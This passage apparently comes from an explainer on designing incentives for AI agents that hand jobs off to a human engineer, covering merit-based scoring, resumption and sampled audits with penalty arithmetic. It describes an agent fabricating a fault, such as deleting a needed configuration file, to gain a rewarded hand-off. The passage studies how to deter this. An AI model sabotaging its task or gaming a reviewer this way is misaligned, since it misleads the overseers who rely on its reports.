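*Scoring on merits* means that a reviewer decides whether the agent was right to hand off the job. The agent gets full credit for a justified hand-off and none for a needless one, so it loses nothing by handing off a job when it has a real problem. But an agent can create the justification itself. If it deletes a configuration file that the job depends on, for example, the job really does need a person. The reviewer therefore has to judge the job as it stood before the agent changed anything, using records that the agent can't alter.

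*Returning the agent to the same task* prevents it from using a stop to escape expected losses, because it still faces them when it resumes. This suits pauses better than hand-offs in which a person finishes the work, and it does not address credit for the human's work. An agent without the merging rule will also get stuck again unless the engineer supplies the rule before the agent resumes. Toyota's supervisors do something similar when they help a worker fix a fault and leave the worker at the same station.

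*Auditing a sample* takes less of the engineer's time than checking everything. In the earlier example of a faked fault, a hand-off was worth 10 to the coding agent. Deleting a file convinced the engineer 40% of the time and was worth 7 on average, 1 more than finishing the job.

Suppose the engineer now audits one in ten accepted hand-offs. An audit detects 80% of fakes, and the agent loses 40 points for each one detected. The average penalty per attempt is 0.4 × 0.1 × 0.8 × 40 = 1.28 points. The agent then averages 5.72 points by faking, so it does better to finish the job.

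The engineer could also audit more often and impose a smaller penalty. The table shows the penalty needed to cancel the gain of 1, and how often an agent could fake 30 faults in a row without being penalized.

| Share of hand-offs audited | Penalty must exceed | Chance that 30 fakes go unpunished |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 31.25 | 38% |
| 25% | 12.5 | 8% |
| 50% | 6.25 | 0.5% |

The combinations of audits and penalties in all three rows deter an agent that knows how likely the penalty is. An agent that learns by trial and error may go a long time without receiving a rare penalty, and until then every successful fake reinforces faking. Frequent audits with moderate penalties are therefore safer during training, though they take more of the engineer's time.

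Auditors also make mistakes. If they wrongly call 5% of real faults fabricated, an honest hand-off loses an average of 0.1 × 0.05 × 40 = 0.2 points under the one-in-ten scheme. An agent whose job is worth only 2 points because of a real fault still gets 9.8 by handing it off, so it still does. But if the designers had made hand-offs worth exactly as much as continuing, as in utility indifference, a loss of 0.2 points would make the agent continue instead.
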